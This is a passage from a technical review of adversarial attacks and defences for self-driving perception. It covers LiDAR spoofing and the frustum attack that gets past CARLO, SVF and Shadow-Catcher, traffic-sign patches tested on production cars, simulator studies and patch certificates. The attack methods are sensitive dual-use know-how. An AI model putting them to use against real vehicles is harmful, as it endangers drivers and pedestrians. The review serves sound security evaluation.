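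Zheng and colleagues give a different reason for Zmask and Jedi. Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the network, and Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, meaning a lot of unpredictable detail. Zheng and colleagues argue that a patch that avoids these signs also loses much of its power to fool the detector. This explanation is better because it concerns the patches rather than the attack algorithm and can be tested. A researcher could optimise patches under increasingly strict entropy limits and measure how much they still harm an undefended detector. The natural-looking patches in APDE offer some support, since they were much weaker than the colourful ones, although they still cut the AP by about 20 points.

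Zmask and Jedi also had less protection to lose, because both had scored far below PAD on the stored patches. Even when an adaptive attack lowers their scores only a little further, the detector still misses many people.

### How false points fool a LiDAR detector

In a LiDAR spoofing attack, an attacker fires a laser pulse at the sensor, which then records a point where there is nothing. The timing of the pulse sets the point's apparent distance, and a delay of 100 billionths of a second corresponds to 15 metres.

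An attacker can spoof a nearby car with far fewer LiDAR points than a real one would produce. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) report in *Shadow-Catcher* that, in the KITTI recordings, a car 5 to 10 metres away has 2,040 points on average and a car 35 to 40 metres away has 73. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that about 60 false points were enough to make detectors report a car directly ahead. Detectors learn during training that a car may have few points, because many cars in the data are far away or partly hidden behind others, but they do not learn that an unobstructed car close by must have many more.

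Sun and colleagues copied the sparse LiDAR point patterns of partly hidden cars and placed them 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle to create fake cars. The attack used no knowledge of the detectors and succeeded in about 80% of attempts on average across three designs. Training on scenes with fake cars helped little, reducing the success rate from 83.6% to 70.1% on the PointPillars detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. It also lowered average precision on the hardest real cars by more than ten points.

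### Defences that check physical consistency

Sun and colleagues built two defences on the physical fact that the detectors ignore. The first, CARLO, checks each reported car after detection. It uses two measures:

$$f=\frac{\text{empty cells inside the box}}{\text{all cells inside the box}}\qquad\qquad g=\frac{\text{points behind the box}}{\text{all points in the direction of the box}}$$

A cell counts as empty if a laser beam has passed through it. Suppose 2,000 beams point towards a spot 6 metres ahead. If a real car is there, perhaps 1,900 of them stop at its surface and 100 pass through windows or past its edges, so $g$ is 0.05. If an attacker puts 60 false points at the same spot, the other 1,940 beams hit the road and buildings beyond it, and $g$ is 0.97. Because $g$ takes only about 5 milliseconds to compute, CARLO uses it to decide the clear cases and uses the slower $f$ for the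 rest.

Their second defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector itself. A segmentation network first processes the points as seen from the sensor's position and estimates the probability that each one belongs to a vehicle. The detector then receives the points with these probabilities. From the sensor's position, the points of a real car lie close together, while a few false points are scattered among the background points.

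CARLO reduced the attack's average success rate from about 80% to 5.5%, and SVF reduced it to 2.3%. All of CARLO's false alarms were for vehicles at least 40 metres away.

Sun and colleagues also tried to break both defences with attacks designed around how each defence worked. Against CARLO, the attack looked for false points that would make the detector draw a smaller box, because the points would then shield a larger share of the box and make it look less empty. Against SVF, the attack tried to raise the probabilities from the segmentation network, but it never got the average above 0.2, whereas real vehicles average 0.73. They concluded that both defences withstood adaptive attacks, but added that other researchers might find stronger ones.

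Both attacks could only move, turn or stretch a pattern of false points as a whole, which barely changed the size of the box. They also still placed the fake car close by and in the open, which is the situation both defences recognise. The SVF test measured only the segmentation scores, not whether the complete detector reported a car.

Shadow-Catcher, the defence by Hau and colleagues, uses the empty region behind an object, which laser beams cannot reach. In 120 KITTI scenes, they found such a shadow for 597 of 607 objects. For every reported object, the defence calculates where the shadow should be. A LiDAR at height $H$ and an object of height $h$ at distance $d$ give a shadow of length

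$$l=d\cdot\frac{h}{H-h},$$

so a car 1.5 metres high and 8 metres from a LiDAR at a height of 2 metres should leave an empty strip 24 metres long. If the strip contains too many points, a second classifier decides whether the object is fake or whether an attacker has put false points into the shadow of a real one.

Hau and colleagues considered attacks that make their defence reject real objects, since a defence that rejects objects gives attackers a new way to hide them. They reported that it recognised abnormal shadows with more than 94% accuracy and withstood such attacks from someone with full knowledge of it. They set its effective range at 10 metres because, beyond that distance, the LiDAR records so few points that an attacker with 200 false ones could also imitate a shadow.

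### Fake cars in line with real ones

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, changed the position of the fake car, placing its false points on the line of sight from the vehicle to a real car, either in front of that car or behind it. They called this the frustum attack, because the lines of sight to the real car form a pyramid with its tip at the sensor, known as a frustum. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is, but nothing about the perception system.

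In one example, a real car 25 metres away has 238 points, and there are 20 false points about 7 metres behind it. The real car blocks the beams that would reveal a fake car in the open, so almost none reach the space behind the fake. $g$ is therefore close to zero, and CARLO accepts the detection. A detector that combined camera and LiDAR placed the car at the false points instead of its true position.

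Hallyburton and colleagues tested each defence with nearly 25,000 attacks on KITTI recordings. Each attack added 10 to 200 false points between 5 and 16 metres behind a real car. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded despite the defence.

| Defence | Physical rule it checks | Gap that the attack uses | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Few laser beams pass through a car | A real car has already stopped the beams | 92.3% to 100% on seven detectors |
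| SVF | A car's points lie together in the sensor's view | The false points lie within the outline of a real car | 90.3% on one detector |
| Shadow-Catcher | A car leaves an empty region behind it | The fake car stands in a real car's shadow | 57.8% to 91.0% on five detectors |

The rules are correct, but none of the defences checks whether the evidence for a car comes from another car nearby. The earlier adaptive tests could not have exposed this gap because they always kept the fake car in the open.

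Sun and colleagues defined the attacker's goal as making a fake car appear 5 to 8 metres ahead, and Hallyburton and colleagues confirmed that both CARLO and SVF work well against the original attack at that distance. The frustum attack used the same equipment limit of 200 points and less knowledge, but it had a different goal, so strictly speaking it does not refute Sun and colleagues' claim. It showed that defending against fake cars at 5 to 8 metres is not enough to protect a moving vehicle, which has to react to cars much farther away.

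CARLO has two more weaknesses beyond close range. When Hallyburton and colleagues placed the ordinary fake car 30 metres away in the open, the attack succeeded about as often as it did without CARLO. Fewer beams point towards a distant object, so CARLO has more trouble telling fake cars from real ones. An attacker can also hide a real car that the undefended detector reports correctly, by putting random points behind it so that CARLO rejects it as fake. With 200 points, this worked in more than 40% of attempts on cars 50 metres away.

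The results for Shadow-Catcher are the worst of the three, because it also rejected most of the real objects.

| Detector | Attacks that got past Shadow-Catcher | Real objects it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| Frustum-PointNet | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| AVOD | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNet | 90.5% | 64.4% |
| PointPillars | 91.0% | 68.0% |

With every detector in the table, a fake car was more likely to be accepted than a real one. The lowest attack success rate, 57.8%, coincides with the highest share of rejected real objects, so it is due more to indiscriminate rejection than to any ability to recognise fakes. The share of attacks stopped does not show this on its own.

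These figures are far from the 94% that Hau and colleagues reported. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute the gap to the original test, which used the objects' true positions instead of a detector's less exact boxes, adjusted its settings on the test data and covered only 200 scenes. They had to rebuild all three defences because no source code was available, so differences in the rebuilt version may also have contributed to the gap. Some real cars may have failed the check because the false points lay in their shadows.

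All the attacks in the comparison put the fake car behind a real one. CARLO may do better against a fake car in front, because the real car's points would then lie behind the fake one. The attacks on the defences were also simulated in recorded data. Hallyburton and colleagues used real laser equipment to place false points at chosen distances behind a car, but the equipment and the targeted LiDAR stood still.

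### A second sensor as a check

Comparing LiDAR with camera data can expose a fake car created by the standard attack. Hallyburton and colleagues found that three of four detectors that combine the two sensors reported the fake car in less than about 5% of attempts. The exception, EPNet, is prone to false detections even without an attack. The frustum attack gets past this comparison by placing false LiDAR points in the same direction as a real car. The camera sees a car in that direction, but a single image does not directly show its distance, so the detector can take the car's position from the false points. For nearly every real car 15 to 40 metres away, at least one combination of distance and number of false points produced a fake car. This result counts the best attack for each car, so it is not directly comparable with the 5% for single attempts.

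LIFE, a defence from 2021, compares camera and LiDAR data in three ways. Hallyburton and colleagues did not test LIFE, but they argue convincingly that it should miss the frustum attack, because two of its comparisons project the LiDAR points onto the flat camera image, where the false points fall on a real car, and the third checks only a small set of positions. LIFE's developers had already reported that it commonly misses false points behind or very close to existing objects.

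*Navigating Threats* (2024), a later survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes these defences more modestly. It presents CARLO as protection against basic spoofing, particularly fake cars close ahead. It also describes a defence in which nearby vehicles exchange LiDAR scans and look for contradictions. This could help against the frustum attack, since a car that blocks one vehicle's view of the fake's location may not block another's. The defence works only if other vehicles are nearby and send genuine data.

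Shadows can also reveal real objects that an attack has hidden from the detector. Hau and Demetriou (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, search the LiDAR data for empty regions and locate the obstacles that cause them. A test of this method needs to include the obvious adaptive attack, which would fill the empty region with false points.

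### How many driving defences faced an adaptive test

*On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews research from 2017 to 2021 on attacks and defences for automated driving. Eight of the papers it covers proposed a total of nine defences, and three of those papers included some form of adaptive test. Six of the nine defences are consistency checks, which compare suspicious data with another source or with a physical rule.

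The three tests differed greatly in strength. One team applied existing attacks to its own defence model, and the developers of LIFE attacked the camera and the LiDAR at the same time. According to the review, only Sun and colleagues designed attacks around the assumptions of their defences, but the frustum attack got past both of those defences in more than 90% of cases. The review marks all three papers as robust to adaptive attacks, so an assessor who counts such marks would learn little about how the defences perform against a new attack.

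The count is now several years old, and Shen and colleagues expected the practice to spread. But *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still recommends several countermeasures without testing any of them. It explains that defences would have obscured the differences between the attacks, and that computationally heavy defences exceeded the computing and time limits of its platforms.

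### Two camera models that should agree

A consistency check does not need a second sensor. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, run two models on the same camera image. One draws boxes around objects, and the other, a segmentation model, outlines them pixel by pixel. An attack on one model usually affects the other differently. If $M$ is the number of objects on which the models agree in position and label, and $N_{\text{det}}$ and $N_{\text{seg}}$ are the numbers that each model reports, their consistency score simplifies to

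$$C=\frac{2M}{N_{\text{det}}+N_{\text{seg}}}.$$

If one model reports ten objects and the other reports eight, and seven match, the score is 14/18, or 0.78. The system raises an alarm when the score falls below a chosen threshold.

In their first test, on 1,000 driving images, Chen and colleagues attacked one model at a time with small changes to the whole image. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a lower consistency score than a randomly chosen clean one. A useless detector has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. All 30 pairs of models scored above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999.

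Next they attacked both models at once, and finally they added a term that rewards agreement between the models:

$$L_{\text{total}}=\beta\, L_{\text{con}}+(1-\beta)\left(L_{\text{det}}+L_{\text{seg}}\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{det}}$ and $L_{\text{seg}}$ measure the errors of the two models, $L_{\text{con}}$ measures the similarity of their outputs, and $\beta$ sets the balance.

| Attack | Detection mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
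|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detection model only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation model only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both models, rewarding agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The last attack made both models nearly useless and raised the consistency score to 0.52, more than halfway from the lowest values to the clean value. The AUC fell as $\beta$ increased but was still 0.95 at $\beta = 0.995$. This is a much better test than most driving defences have received, because it attacks the complete system and directly targets the signal the defence uses.

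But the attack targeted a proxy for that signal. The defence counts matching objects in the final outputs, while the attack compared the models' preliminary proposals, before the step that removes duplicates. Two sets of proposals can be similar overall and still lead to different final objects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could improve this part of the attack, so the 0.95 is an upper bound on how well the detector does against an informed attacker.

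Chen and colleagues recommend pairing models with similar designs, because standard attacks made the outputs of such pairs disagree most. But the scores in the table match a pair whose networks extract features in different ways. An attacker may find it easier to steer two similar networks towards the same wrong answer, so the recommended pairs need their own adaptive test.

A more basic problem is that the score covers the whole image. Suppose both models correctly report ten objects and an attack hides one pedestrian from one of them. The score is 18/19, or 0.95, which is above the average of 0.91 for clean images. If the attack hides the pedestrian from both models, the score is a perfect 1. The experiments used attacks that ruined nearly all detections in the image. These are the easiest to notice, but an attack that hides a single pedestrian is just as dangerous for a vehicle.

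False alarms also matter more on the road than an AUC suggests. The detector processes about 20 images per second, so wrongly flagging 1% of clean images would cause about 12 false alarms per minute.

Chen and colleagues also drove a test car towards a printed stop sign with a pattern optimised to fool the detection model. That model missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still detected it, and the system recorded the attack without passing the alarm to the driving software. The pattern targeted only one of the two models, so this was a physical version of the standard attack. An adaptive version would need a printed sign that both models miss.

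## Attack tests on whole vehicles and in driving simulators

Most of the attacks described so far end at the output of the perception system, but the danger on the road is that the car then brakes, swerves or drives on when it should not. A component-level test measures the output of one module, while a system-level test measures the behaviour of the car. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a simulator study of pedestrians wearing adversarial patches on their T-shirts, measured whether the software detected the pedestrians at the component level and whether the car came to a complete stop at the system level.

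### Why a perception error need not change the driving

A missed detection may not change how a vehicle drives if the object is still too far away to require braking, or if the object tracker already has it on its list. The tracker links detections from successive images and keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it. A 2022 review of attacks and defences by Shen and colleagues cites an estimate that an attack can fool a camera detector up to 98% of the time without affecting the tracker's results.

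One simulator study tested how a car responds to three published attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector: ShapeShifter, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) and Seeing Isn't Believing (SIB). The simulated car approached the sign at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph (16 to 48 km/h), in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather, for 45 combinations in all. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of the images taken within 10 metres. At 10 mph, RP2 and SIB each hid it in 50 consecutive images. Yet RP2 and SIB never made the car cross the stop line, and ShapeShifter did so only at 10 mph.

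The car had usually detected the sign from farther away, and the tracker still stored it when the attack took effect. At 10 mph, the car takes 2.2 seconds to cover the last 10 metres, long enough for the tracker to delete the sign, but at 25 mph it takes only 0.9 seconds. A tracker that deletes undetected signs sooner would have been easier to defeat, so the result applies to the detector and tracker together, at the settings used.

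Conversely, errors that barely affect the perception score can cause a crash. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, inserted detection errors into the input of two planners in five simulated traffic scenes. They first adjusted the system until it had no collisions when tested in each scene with 100 random samples of a real detector's typical errors. Then they searched for errors that caused a collision while keeping the perception score as high as possible.

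In a left turn across traffic, one missed detection in 390 and position errors averaging 6 centimetres were enough to cause a collision, although the sequence had a nuScenes detection score of 0.98 out of 1. Most of the discovered errors scored better than 99% of the real detector's results on recorded scenes. By the calculation used earlier for 300 random draws, 100 samples without a collision rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

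Sadeghi and colleagues' experiment shows that a high perception score cannot replace a test of the car's driving. They did not show that anyone could cause these errors with a patch or a laser. Small random changes to the error sequences tended to remove the collision, so each failure occupies only a small region of the possible errors.

### How few studies test the whole system

Of the 63 attacks and defences in Shen and colleagues' review, 16 (25.4%) had any system-level test. For attacks and defences on camera object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%. All the attack studies in a comparable review of drone security tested the whole system, as did 94% of those in a review of speech recognition. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the fact that an automated test vehicle costs about $250,000 and that researchers have to do a lot of engineering before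 a driving simulator can run their attacks.

In a later count, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) narrowed 9,748 search results to 1,125 by place of publication and kept 21 papers as highly relevant. This suggests that the literature was still small, but it doesn't give a rate of system-level testing comparable to the earlier percentage, because many of the other results were probably on different subjects.

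A test can use a driving simulator without being system-level. Zhu and colleagues put their patches on simulated trucks, took images from several viewpoints and scored only the detector on those images, so no car had to react to the trucks.

### Published patches on four production cars

Outsiders can rarely inspect the software in a production car, but they can test how the car responds to altered traffic signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) did this with four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. They reported the work in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

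Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks, which try to stop the car from recognising a sign, because these directly defeat the function's purpose. They chose the three published methods whose printed patches had worked as transferred attacks: RP2, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three. On research models the rebuilt attacks succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the later results.

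The researchers made each patch on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. The cars therefore had five sign-recognition functions to attack with six patches each, or 30 combinations.

The researchers drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph, three times per combination, on an empty car park roof on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it. The test covered the complete sign recognition product but did not measure whether a car would brake.

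| Attack | Success on other models in the original papers | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The attack with the best published results failed completely, although its developers had reported success against one unnamed production car. RP2, which had the weakest published results, worked. The two successful patches fooled the stop sign function of the car that recognised both stop and speed limit signs, and each worked in all three runs. None of the six patches for speed limit signs worked on that car.

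The 6.67% is an average over patches, so it applies to an attacker who picks a published patch without knowing which ones work. An attacker who knew which patch to use would have succeeded every time on that stop sign function. If each function is judged by its worst result, one in five failed.

Three runs are also very few. If a patch worked in 60% of approaches, it would still fail in all three runs about 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not change the result, because the car has many chances to detect the sign in each approach. That is reasonable, but the chances within one approach share the same light, print and route.

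They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate uses the total sales of five brands and assumes that each brand's models share the same system. They tested one model each from four of these brands, so the true share is probably lower.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues noticed that the displays did not follow the detector from moment to moment. To find out why, they parked each car, put a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, and then took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars responded as though it were still there, even after 60 seconds. These systems store the sign's type and location until the car passes that location, however long that takes, whereas a tracker typically drops a lost object within about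 three seconds.

This changes what an attack has to achieve. Suppose the car has $m$ moments during its approach at which it could detect a sign and store it, and the attack works at moment $j$ with probability $f_j$. A hiding attack has to work at all of them, because one correct detection is enough to store the real sign. An attack that creates a false sign has to work only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j\qquad\qquad P_{\text{false sign}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}\left(1-f_j\right)$$

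If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each of five moments in an approach, hiding an object at all five succeeds in about 3% of approaches, while making the vehicle detect a false sign at least once succeeds in about 97%. The usual score, an average over all images, would be 50% for both.

The number of moments is $m=d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the time it needs to store a detection, which was at most one second in the tests. For a sign visible from 50 metres and $t=1$ second, there are about 22 moments at 5 mph and fewer than four at 30 mph. A patch that works 80% of the time at each moment would hide the sign in less than 1% of approaches at 5 mph, but in more than 40% at 30 mph. The slow driving on the car park roof may therefore have made the cars look harder to attack than they would be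 in traffic. Speed had the opposite effect in Shen and colleagues' simulation, because slow driving gave the tracker time to discard the stored detection.

Wang and colleagues used the same reasoning to rescore the attacks on research models, with printed signs at distances up to 30 metres. The table shows attacks made with full knowledge of the detector.

| Hiding attack | Average over images | With sign memory |
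|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of images between 5 and 10 metres, so the system had a good chance to store the sign. When the researchers tried the patches on six other detectors, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. When the system had sign memory, SIB's false signs succeeded much more often than its hiding attack. The rates were 87.6% and 45.1% when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and 64.2% and 12.4% on other detectors.

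The formulas treat the moments as independent, which is doubtful. A patch that fails at 20 metres will probably fail at 18 metres for the same reason, and on the real cars every patch worked either in all three runs or in none. If successes and failures cluster, hiding a sign is easier and creating a false one is harder than the formulas imply.

Memory also cannot explain all the patches' failures on the cars. All six patches failed on the car that recognised only stop signs, although it was the one that did not keep them in memory, at least not for 20 seconds. The car that two patches defeated did store stop signs, so those patches must have hidden the sign throughout the approach. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor and leave open why one car's stop sign function was so vulnerable.

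### What the failed patches establish

All the patches in the car tests were transferred attacks, and nobody chose an attack with sign memory in mind. The 28 failures show that published hiding patches made for research detectors seldom work on these products. They are much weaker evidence about whether an attacker could succeed by studying one car model and designing an attack for it.

Sign memory makes it hard to hide a sign but easy to create a false one, which suggests that such an attacker would try to create one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to produce patterns that people take for logos or graffiti and detectors take for traffic signs. The patterns fooled the commercial sign recognition systems of two leading car brands in 97% of tests across two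 sign types. These were also transferred attacks, so knowledge of the cars' software does not explain the difference from the other study's 6.67%. The two studies had different goals and may have used different cars.

In Shen and colleagues' simulator, these patterns caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while the earlier attacks used for comparison never did. This result does not fit the rule that one false detection is enough to cause a stop. Many trackers confirm an object only after several detections, which would filter out a false sign that appears in a single image. Whether an attack needs one false detection or several depends on the system's design, and a tester can find out by experiment.

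It can also be unclear whether detecting a false sign is an error. In Ma and colleagues' user study, 68% of participants recognised the images from one earlier method as real traffic signs. Software that reads such an image as a stop sign gives the same answer as most people, so a test of false signs needs human judgements as well as the detector's output.

### How much a real attacker knows

Two thirds of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' review assumed a white-box attacker, 24.1% assumed partial knowledge, and only 9.3% were black-box. Wang and colleagues consider full knowledge unrealistic for production cars, because makers keep the software closed and there is no effective general way to reconstruct it. They therefore tested only transferred attacks.

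In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues attacked the vision model of openpilot, a driver-assistance system in production use whose model is public. They altered the part of recorded video images that showed the car ahead. When that car was within 20 metres, random noise changed the estimated distance by 0.30 metres on average, while an attack that followed the model's gradient changed it by 34.45 metres. They measured only the distance estimate, not whether a car would brake too late.

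Even an attack with full knowledge of the model can be a weak test. In the same study, a stop sign detector kept an mAP of 95.1 under the many-step gradient attack, but only 72.7 under a one-step attack and 70.5 under random noise. Unless the attacks had different size limits, the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues indicate that the many-step attack was not working properly on this detector.

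An attacker can also learn a lot about a car's weaknesses without seeing any code. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented their cars, and needed a little over two hours per car to test two normal signs and 12 attacked ones. Anyone who did the same would have found which patches defeat the vulnerable car, and could then have used them on others of the same model. Some attackers may know nothing about the vehicle they target, but anyone who can rent a car of the same model can test attacks on it first.

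Transferred attacks help estimate how often attacks will succeed now, given what attackers know. A white-box test shows how much protection would remain if the design leaked, and a leak could affect every car with the same software at once. A maker that relies on secrecy can reasonably state this in its threat model, but its robustness claim then holds only while the design stays secret.

### A search for a way past one protection

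Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, built a tool called PARAPET to look for conditions that defeat a particular protection. In *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022), they argue against the usual practice of testing every vehicle on the same data. One protection may do better than another on a fixed test set even if an attacker could more easily find new inputs that defeat it.

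The tested protection compares the output of two camera detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, with the car's GPS position and a map of stop signs. When the sources disagree suspiciously, it alerts the driver and hands control to them. The baseline was a trivial protection that never raises an alert.

The attacker has no access to the car's internal systems but knows everything about Faster R-CNN, which is public. Such partial knowledge is plausible for products that use public components. The attacker covers a stop sign with a ShapeShifter pattern and can vary the pattern's strength, the sign's height and its tilt in three directions. The tool simulates each drive and scores the attack. The attack scores highest when the car misses the sign without an alert, scores lower when the alert comes too late, and gains a little from an unnecessary alert. Conspicuous changes lower the score.

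The two protections scored differently on disturbances that triggered the alert but similarly on another subset of the disturbances. A fixed test made up of that subset could not have distinguished the working protection from one that does nothing.

The team then searched for a disturbance that would defeat the working protection. They used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the five numbers and uses it to choose the next test. After 100 starting runs and 150 search steps, they had found no disturbance that caused unsafe behaviour. Each simulation took about an hour, and the experiments took more than ten days in total.

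The search did not find a way past the protection with this method, this budget and these five numbers. This result also gives a rough minimum for the effort an attacker working the same way would need. It does not give a probability that the protection is safe. The tests were chosen deliberately, so the calculation for random draws does not apply, and 150 steps are few for five dimensions, since trying every combination of just three values per number would take 243 runs.

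The search also did not challenge the protection's central assumption that an attack will disturb the usual agreement between the two detectors. ShapeShifter's pattern targets one of them. The search could move and tilt the sign or change the pattern's strength, but it could not optimise a pattern to fool both detectors together. That would be the obvious adaptive attack, although the map would still indicate that a stop sign should be there. Running the same search on a protection with a known weakness would also help, because it would show how many steps the method needs to find it.

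To check the simulator, the team printed three of the attacked signs, with low, average and high scores, and drove a real car with a camera towards them in a car park. The scores differed from the simulated ones, but their order was the same. This is weak support, since three scores would match in order by chance one time in six. Shen and colleagues have more evidence from a similar setting. They compared stop sign detections under a ShapeShifter attack in 20 real drives with those in their simulator and found an average correlation of 0.75.

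### Simulators in which the car responds

In a closed-loop simulation, the car's steering and braking determine what its sensors record next, so a small error can grow into a large one. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed loop on a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. Both systems turn sensor data directly into driving commands. The attacks affected only the cameras. One simulated the blur that sound waves can cause in a stabilised camera, one added ghost objects to the images, and one imitated electromagnetic interference that produces coloured strips.

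The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. A car that finishes the route but hits two other vehicles scores $100\times0.6\times0.6=36$. The table gives some of the scores. The simulator ran at 20 images per second, so disturbing every 11th image means about two disturbances per second.

| Disturbance | Images affected | Transfuser | Interfuser |
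|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | every one | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur | every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Interference, high | every one | 0.3 | 60 |
| Interference, high | every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| Interference, high | every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Both systems drove very badly when every image was blurred. The interference results were erratic. Transfuser drove perfectly when every fourth image was disturbed, yet scored 21.6 when only every 11th was. Interfuser did better under some attacks than with no attack, because without one it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. In 5 of the 36 attacked settings, a system scored at least as well as it did without an attack.

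None of these attacks was designed for Transfuser or Interfuser, and Sahu and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the coloured strips happen to cover something important at a critical moment. An assessor who tested only high interference on every fourth image would have passed Transfuser, and one who tested only every 11th would have passed Interfuser. A perfect score on a single route may reflect lucky timing, so a tester needs many routes and repeated runs, or an attacker who chooses when to interfere.

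Sahu and colleagues also trained a separate network to recognise the three attacks, and it classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. The test samples came from a different route but contained the attacks used in training. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed the attacker does not know about the detector. They consider adaptive versions difficult because these would need very precise sounds or electromagnetic signals. That reasoning is fair for two of the attacks but not for the ghost objects, which the attacker adds digitally.

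Testing platforms are starting to combine prepared attacks with tests made for the system under test. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a closed-loop platform that can connect CARLA to driving software, the hardware it runs on, or a real vehicle. It includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks and generates difficult traffic situations for each system it tests. The generated situations are closer to an adaptive test, but a high score against the prepared attacks would be open to the same doubts as a high score on AutoAttack.

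The attacker's ability to optimise also matters when the target is the planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against planners in NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded drives. A single patch used for all scenes lowered the score of the planner GTRS-Dense by at most 3.3%, but attacks that changed the images digitally did substantial damage to the same planner. The paper attributes the small drop to the limits on optimising one patch for every scene, not to general robustness. The result is still relevant to a threat model that allows only one fixed patch, but a better search for that patch could lower the score further.

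## Proofs that cover every attack of a stated kind

When an attack on a defence fails, a better search might still have succeeded. A certificate rules out that possibility for the input it covers. For adversarial patches, it typically guarantees that no single patch of a given size can change the answer on that image, whatever its pattern or position.

### Interval bounds, the starting point in 2020

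Chiang and colleagues produced the first certificates against patches by calculating interval bounds. For one patch position, they let each pixel inside the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and kept all other pixels fixed. From these ranges they calculated the lowest and highest value each unit in the network's first layer could reach, then did the same for each later layer up to the output. If the lowest score of the right class is above the highest score of every other class, no pattern at that position can cause a misclassification. They repeated the calculation for every position.

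Suppose an image has three pixels with the values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, a patch covers one pixel, and the right class leads by

$$m=x_1-0.5\,x_2+x_3=1.4 .$$

The worst patch on the first pixel cuts the lead to 0.5, on the second to 1.0 and on the third to 0.8. The lead stays positive in all three cases, so the image has a certificate.

In a deep network the ranges grow from layer to layer, because the calculation combines extreme values that could never occur together. Developers have to train the network to keep the ranges narrow, which greatly reduces its accuracy. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) lists results on CIFAR-10 for a patch covering 2.4% of the image. The network classified 47.8% of clean images correctly and had certificates for 30.8%. The paper describes the method as computationally infeasible on ImageNet.

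### How PatchCleanser's masks work

PatchCleanser hides parts of the image and leaves the classifier unchanged. If a mask hides the whole patch, the attacker cannot influence the classifier's answer. The defender does not know where the patch is, so at least one mask must completely cover each possible patch location. For a patch $p$ pixels wide and masks placed $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be $p+s-1$ pixels wide.

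For example, a two-pixel patch has eight possible positions in a one-dimensional image of nine pixels. If the masks start two pixels apart, each must be three pixels wide so that one of them always hides the whole patch. Four masks are enough: A hides pixels 1–3, B hides 3–5, C hides 5–7 and D hides 7–9.

To certify a clean image of a stop sign, the tester runs the classifier with each mask alone and with each pair of masks, ten runs in all, and doesn't need to build a patch. If the answer is "stop" every time, the image is certified.

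In use, the defence first applies each mask alone. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the most common one and adds every mask in the set as a second mask. If all the two-mask answers match that mask's single-mask answer, it returns that answer. If no answer passes this check, it returns the most common single-mask answer.

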